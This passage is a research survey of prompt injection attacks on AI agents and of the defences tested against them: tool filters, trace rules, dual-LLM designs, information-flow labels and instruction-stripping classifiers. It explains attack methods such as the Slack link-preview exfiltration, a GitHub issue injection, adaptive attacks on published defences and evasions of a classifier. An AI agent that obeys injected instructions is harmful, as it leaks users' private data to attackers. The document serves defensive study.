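A tool filter was among the most effective defences tested. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's task, and the software withheld the rest. An agent asked to summarise email would have no tool for sending it. The filter reduced the attacker's success rate to 7.5%, but it cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the tests. A separate detector of injected text also blocked many attacks, but its many false alarms made the agent much less useful.

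Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes an expanded version with more than 900 pairs of tasks.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a developer can easily build a defence that stops any single attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at specific defences. Many later developers tested their defences only against the attacks included with AgentDojo or against other fixed collections.

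In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Tramèr, who had worked on AgentDojo, measured how much this matters by testing 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from making a model break its own rules. The team's software wrote candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used them to write better attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

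On AgentDojo, two defences that used prompts to keep the model on the user's task had limited the success rate of fixed attacks to as low as 1%, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Separate detectors did little better. Three of the four had failure rates above 90%, and the fourth had a failure rate of 71%.

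These attackers had advantages that a stranger filing a GitHub issue would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they could see how suspicious the detector rated each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. But they also ran a competition in which more than 500 people with limited information about the systems together broke every defence they faced.

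*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that refined its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that inspected the model's replies before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited that kind of check because the attacker was after particular secrets planted in advance. Code can search a reply for a known password, but it could have caught the move to South America in the GitHub demonstration only if the owner had thought to list it beforehand.

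### Current models

Models have become much harder to hijack with known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

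Such scores depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5's rate was 2.0% on an earlier version and 4.8% on the September version, which has nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

Anthropic also reported a harder test on coding tasks, using an attacking program that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Given 200 attempts per scenario, the program broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions, it succeeded in 18 scenarios and on 2.05% of attempts. If each attempt had an equal and independent 2.05% chance of success, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have been broken. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain scenarios, which makes an average rate a poor guide to the safety of any particular agent. Without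 probes, the program broke the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7 scenarios, so the most capable model was not the most resistant.

An outside test of newer models also found large differences. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor inserted attacks into long office tasks. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0%. The margins of error for the last two overlap. The average for the original 21 models was 34.9%, and the worst was Grok 4.5 at 91.4%. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to choose ones that work, but real attackers would also choose attacks that work.

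The gap between fixed and adapted attacks was still there in August 2026. Anthropic had commissioned a test of auto mode, a safeguard in its coding agent that blocks dangerous tool calls, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack designed for auto mode, which Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack succeeded in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but one success would have been enough to steal the data.

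## Rules and designs that limit what an agent can do

Attackers can keep rewriting an injection until a detector stops recognising it. In the short workshop paper *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024), Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including Fischer and Vechev, had already concluded that security should not rely on detection. They argued that a detector trained on known injections will always be vulnerable to new kinds, such as instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, which earlier detectors had never encountered. They proposed limiting what the agent can do, whatever it has read.

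Their main example was a leak through Slack. A user asks an agent to read a spreadsheet of customer feedback and send them the five most negative comments in a Slack message. This looks safe because the message goes only to the user. But by default Slack fetches a preview of any link in a message. An attacker can submit feedback that instructs the agent to include a link whose address contains an encoded copy of the spreadsheet. When Slack fetches the preview, the attacker's server records the address, and the attacker can decode the data even if the user never clicks the link. Balunović and colleagues made this work on two widely used systems, which they did not name. The providers fixed the problem after hearing of it.

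The researchers also ran a detector from ProtectAI on five rows of feedback. It labelled a harmless row, in which a customer praised the product and mentioned a token, as an injection with a score of 0.9914. It labelled the row containing the attack as safe with a score of 0.5896. If the score is the detector's confidence in its label, the attack's injection score was about 0.41, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged the harmless row. The test shows how easily someone could get past this detector, but five rows that the researchers wrote themselves can't establish an error rate.

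### Matching a rule against a trace

They proposed a security analyser that works on the agent's trace, the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Before the agent's next tool call runs, the analyser adds the call to the trace and checks the whole trace against a policy, a set of rules that forbid certain actions.

Each rule has variables and conditions. The rule against the Slack leak has one variable for a tool output and another for a tool call. Its conditions are that the output comes from a tool that reads Google Sheets or Google Docs, that the call sends a Slack message with previews switched on, and that the output comes before the call. The analyser tries every way of assigning events in the trace to a rule's variables and raises an error if any assignment meets all the conditions. The developer can return the error to the model as feedback or use it to ask a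 person for confirmation.

The last condition uses what the paper calls the flow operator. For a trace t₁, …, tₙ, the condition a → b holds if a comes before b, that is, if a = tᵢ and b = tⱼ for some i < j. A trace of 100 events has 4,950 pairs of events, which a computer can check almost instantly.

This rule stops the preview leak however the attacker words the injection, and the agent can still send its summary with previews switched off. But the message may still contain the attacker's link, and the user may click it.

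### One repository per session

Invariant Labs developed the analyser into a product called Guardrails. Guardrails enforced its rules through a proxy that carried the agent's traffic to the model and the tools, so a developer could add it by changing a few network addresses. After the GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs published a Guardrails rule that raises an error if two repository calls in the same session specify different repositories or owners.

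Suppose the owner asks the agent to look at the open issues on the Pacman game. The agent lists the issues in the game's repository, and the output includes the attacker's issue. The model follows the injected text and proposes a call to read a file in a private repository. The rule blocks this call because it names a different repository than the first call did. No private data reaches the model, and the agent never opens the public pull request that would have leaked it.

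The rule also blocks harmless work. If the owner asks the agent to copy a bug fix from one of their private projects to another, the agent can read the fix but can't open the second project. This happens even if no stranger has written anything in either repository, because the rule compares only repository names. Invariant's claim that the agent keeps its "full functionality within authorized boundaries" is therefore true only if no authorised task needs two repositories. Still, a developer who alternates between private and public projects can switch by starting a new session, without changing tokens.

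Developers can find such problems in old traces. Invariant Labs reported in July 2024 that it had found and fixed failures in web agents by analysing hundreds of their traces, and in December it released Invariant Explorer, an open-source tool for viewing them. Explorer shows a session step by step, so a developer can find the call where an agent went wrong, write a rule against it, and test the rule on recorded or simulated sessions. Developers could also test the one-repository rule on last month's ordinary sessions to see how often it would have interrupted someone's work.

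### What the word "formal" covers

The analyser is guaranteed to block any call that would complete a match with a rule. Anything the rules don't mention is allowed. An agent under the one-repository rule could still read a private project and email its contents to a stranger, unless another rule forbids that.

The order of events also only roughly tracks the flow of data. After reading the feedback spreadsheet, an agent can't send a colleague a message about lunch with previews on, even if the message contains nothing from the spreadsheet. Within a session, the rule errs on the side of caution, because data can't leave before the agent has read it. But if the agent saves the data in a note in one session and sends the note in another, neither session's trace contains both the reading of the spreadsheet and the sending of its data, so a rule about spreadsheets would miss the leak.

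Some conditions depend on the kind of classifier whose reliability the 2024 paper questioned. Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*, the manual for the rule language, includes a rule that forbids an agent from sending email after it has read a message that a detector flags as suspicious. If the detector misses the injection, the rule does not block the email. The manual warns that such detection is "only a heuristic" and recommends controls on data flow and tool calls as well.

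Rules can also contain mistakes. One rule in the 2024 paper should stop an agent from sending email after it has read a document containing personal data, unless the recipient owns the document. As printed, the rule raises an error when the owner and the recipient are the same, instead of when they differ. If the document belongs to Anna, the analyser would block an email to Anna and allow one to an attacker. The rule also mixes up two variable names, so it was probably a careless illustration and not code that anyone ran. Another rule, meant to restrict code execution after a visit to an unsafe website, matches visits to the trusted site instead.

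A rule in the Guardrails announcement has a subtler fault. It is supposed to catch email to any address outside the company's domain, but misplaced square brackets make it check only the first character after the @ sign. It would stop a message to a Gmail address but let through one to Yahoo or Outlook, because their first letters, y and o, both occur in "ourcompany". Another rule on the same page uses a working version of the pattern. The software would enforce the faulty rule just as strictly, so the guarantee depends on how well each rule has been tested.

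### Six designs for narrower agents

Rules can restrict an agent that already exists. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., June 2025) covers how to build an agent that needs less restricting. Its authors included Fischer, Tramèr and researchers from IBM, Google and elsewhere. They thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they described designs for agents with narrower jobs. They argued that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

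In the strictest design, the action-selector, the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Injected text in the data can't reach the model, but the developer has to foresee every useful action, and the model can't summarise or interpret the results.

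In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before reading any outside data, and software allows only those calls. If the user asks it to send the day's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add another call, though it can change what the email says. The agent also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected. Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program, which can also pass untrusted text to models that have no tools. This allows more complicated tasks, but the model must still plan for data it hasn't seen, and the hostile entry can still alter the email.

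The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading them. The privileged model therefore can't choose its next step based on an email's contents, unless the quarantined model's answer has a tightly restricted form, such as a number.

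Map-reduce is a simpler version for collections of documents. A separate model reads each file and answers only a narrow question, such as whether the file is an invoice. The agent then emails the invoices to the accounts department. A hostile file can still be sent to accounts by mistake, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. The design doesn't work for tasks that require reading several files together.

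Context minimisation addresses injections in the user's own prompt, which may include text copied from a malicious website. The system turns the prompt into a database query, then deletes the prompt before the model writes an answer from the results. Anything in the prompt that isn't in the query therefore doesn't affect the answer.

One of the paper's ten case studies is an assistant for email and calendars. If a user asks it to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, the sender may be an attacker. When the assistant asks for confirmation, an attentive user can catch an obvious leak but will miss data encoded in characters that the screen doesn't display. Plan-then-execute doesn't help much, because the plan already includes searching the user's mail and replying to the sender, and the injected text can influence what the assistant searches for and writes. In the two-model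 design, the quarantined model drafts the reply and can include anything from the private emails it was given. Each design leaves a gap because the user did ask for a reply to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommended combining designs and expected no single one to be enough.

### Labels on the data

Microsoft's Fides can stop that reply if someone has labelled the data correctly. The system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The software blocks the agent from sending the summary to anyone else, whatever the model has decided. Another policy allows consequential actions only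 when no untrusted text has influenced the decision to take them.

Fides stores untrusted tool results in variables, as in the dual LLM design, so the model can continue without reading them. Otherwise, one untrusted email would make everything after it untrusted, and the agent could do little. When the model needs information about the contents, a quarantined model can answer yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer because one bit is too little to carry an injected instruction. This approach is more precise than a rule based only on the order of the agent's actions, because an agent that has stored a spreadsheet in a variable without opening it can still send the message about lunch.

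Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against Fides with its policies switched on. But without an attack, the average share of tasks completed across the four settings fell from about 84% to 50%. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policy checks managed about 42%. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. OpenAI's stronger o1 model used the variables better and completed more tasks.

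The perfect security score is partly due to the labelling. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a company would have to work out for itself where an attacker might write. Their guarantee also doesn't cover information that leaks through the agent's choice of tool calls. Nor does it cover tool poisoning, because they assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy.

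### Removing instructions from tool outputs

In October 2025, Fischer and Beurer-Kellner returned to classifiers with *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model to mark every token in a tool output that belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system. Software deletes those tokens and passes on the rest. For example, it deletes a sentence telling an email assistant to forward bank statements but keeps one telling the human reader to post a form.

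The classifier doesn't have to judge whether an instruction is malicious, which depends on the situation, so Das and colleagues could train the basic version on 4,000 ordinary examples, without a collection of attacks. They chose a 279-million-parameter model that can't follow instructions, to make it harder for an injection to hijack the defence. A false alarm usually removes a few words, whereas one from a conventional detector stops the agent.

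On AgentDojo, an extended version trained partly on synthetic attacks cut the attacker's success rate against GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%. Without an attack, the defended agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 69% for the undefended agent. A conventional detector stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 7% of its tasks. The defense worked less well when the harmful content was not an instruction. In one benchmark's questions about code, the basic version reduced the attacker's success rate only from 35.5% to 35%, because it removed the instructions but left the malicious code.

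Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent. The attackers could read the source code and see which words the defence removed, but did not have the classifier's weights. The defence reduced their success rate from 34.37% to 2.82%. Some got through by putting punctuation inside key words. One attacker, in 360 submissions, rewrote the instruction as a third party's compliance rules. The extended version reduced the rate to 1.69%, but Das and colleagues trained it after the contest, so the attackers had not adapted to it.

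CommandSans fits the 2024 argument only as an additional layer, because it is still a detector and the compliance-rule attack is the kind of new attack that Balunović and colleagues had warned about. Das and colleagues acknowledged that weakness and described a combination of layers as often the most robust defence. They also complained that systems such as Fides reduce what an agent can do and are complicated enough to put developers off. A filter can make successful injections rarer, but only a rule can guarantee a limit on the damage from those that remain.

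The filter's assumption can also fail when the instructions are legitimate. A programmer may want a coding agent to follow instructions that a project's developers wrote for such agents, but CommandSans is designed to remove them. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that CommandSans may also mistake the commanding language of legal and financial documents for instructions to an AI, though nobody had tested this hypothesis.

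### How many requirements software can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted how many requirements in realistic policies could be guaranteed by fixed rules. They collected the requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary software could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Most needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five needed the kind of rule that Invariant and Fides specialised in, about the order of calls or the flow of data.

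Flow rules may still matter for an agent that reads strangers' GitHub issues. These three agents had narrow jobs, and much of what could go wrong was a customer's improper request or the model's own mistake. All five flow and ordering rules were in the medical requirements, which a language model generated because the original benchmark had no such policy.

The agents completed at least as many tasks with the rules in force as without them. GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 36% to 48%, possibly because the agent could see from an error message what it had done wrong and try again. The contrast with Fides makes sense because an airline loses nothing by forbidding refunds on flights that have already departed, while people often want an agent to act on what an email says.

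The other 33 requirements were hard to enforce with such rules. Software can't easily determine whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation, or whether an answer contains an invented fact. A developer could require the customer to type the exact word "compensation", but that would enforce a different and less useful requirement.

### The case for better-trained models

When Snyk bought Invariant, Fischer called for stronger guarantees but didn't say where they should come from. The papers he co-wrote place them in software around the model, though CommandSans is a filter that reduces risk without guaranteeing anything.

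The alternative is to train models to refuse injected instructions and follow their users' policies. This has worked better than a reader of the 2024 paper might expect. In Das and colleagues' tests, an attack that succeeded 34.67% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o succeeded 4.95% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of airline tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%, although they couldn't classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. Better training requires no policy language, doesn't forbid whole categories of useful work, and can help in situations that no rule-writer foresaw. It is also one of the few ways to address the 33 requirements that fixed rules couldn't capture.

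Invariant replied in its post on the GitHub leak that training can't anticipate what every organisation considers secure. Moving text from a private repository to a public one is a leak for one owner and a routine release for another. A well-trained model might request confirmation, but it can't apply a rule that nobody has given it. Even when the rule is in the prompt, as it was for Hong and colleagues' agents, the model sometimes breaks it. There is little reason to accept that risk for a refund or a deletion that software can check in one line. The argument for training is much stronger against designs like Fides, which sacrifice a large share of the agent's usefulness for security, a loss that becomes harder to justify as models improve.

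Invariant had a commercial reason to say that models could not protect themselves, because it sold software to protect them. DevClass noted at the time that Invariant's GitHub post recommended Guardrails and MCP-Scan. The general argument doesn't depend on Invariant's word, since the Carnegie Mellon team reached a similar conclusion about fixed rules. Invariant's claims about its product deserve more suspicion. *Invariant Agent Security*, the overview for prospective users, says the software "blocks prompt injections and agent jailbreaks" but omits the manual's warning about heuristics.
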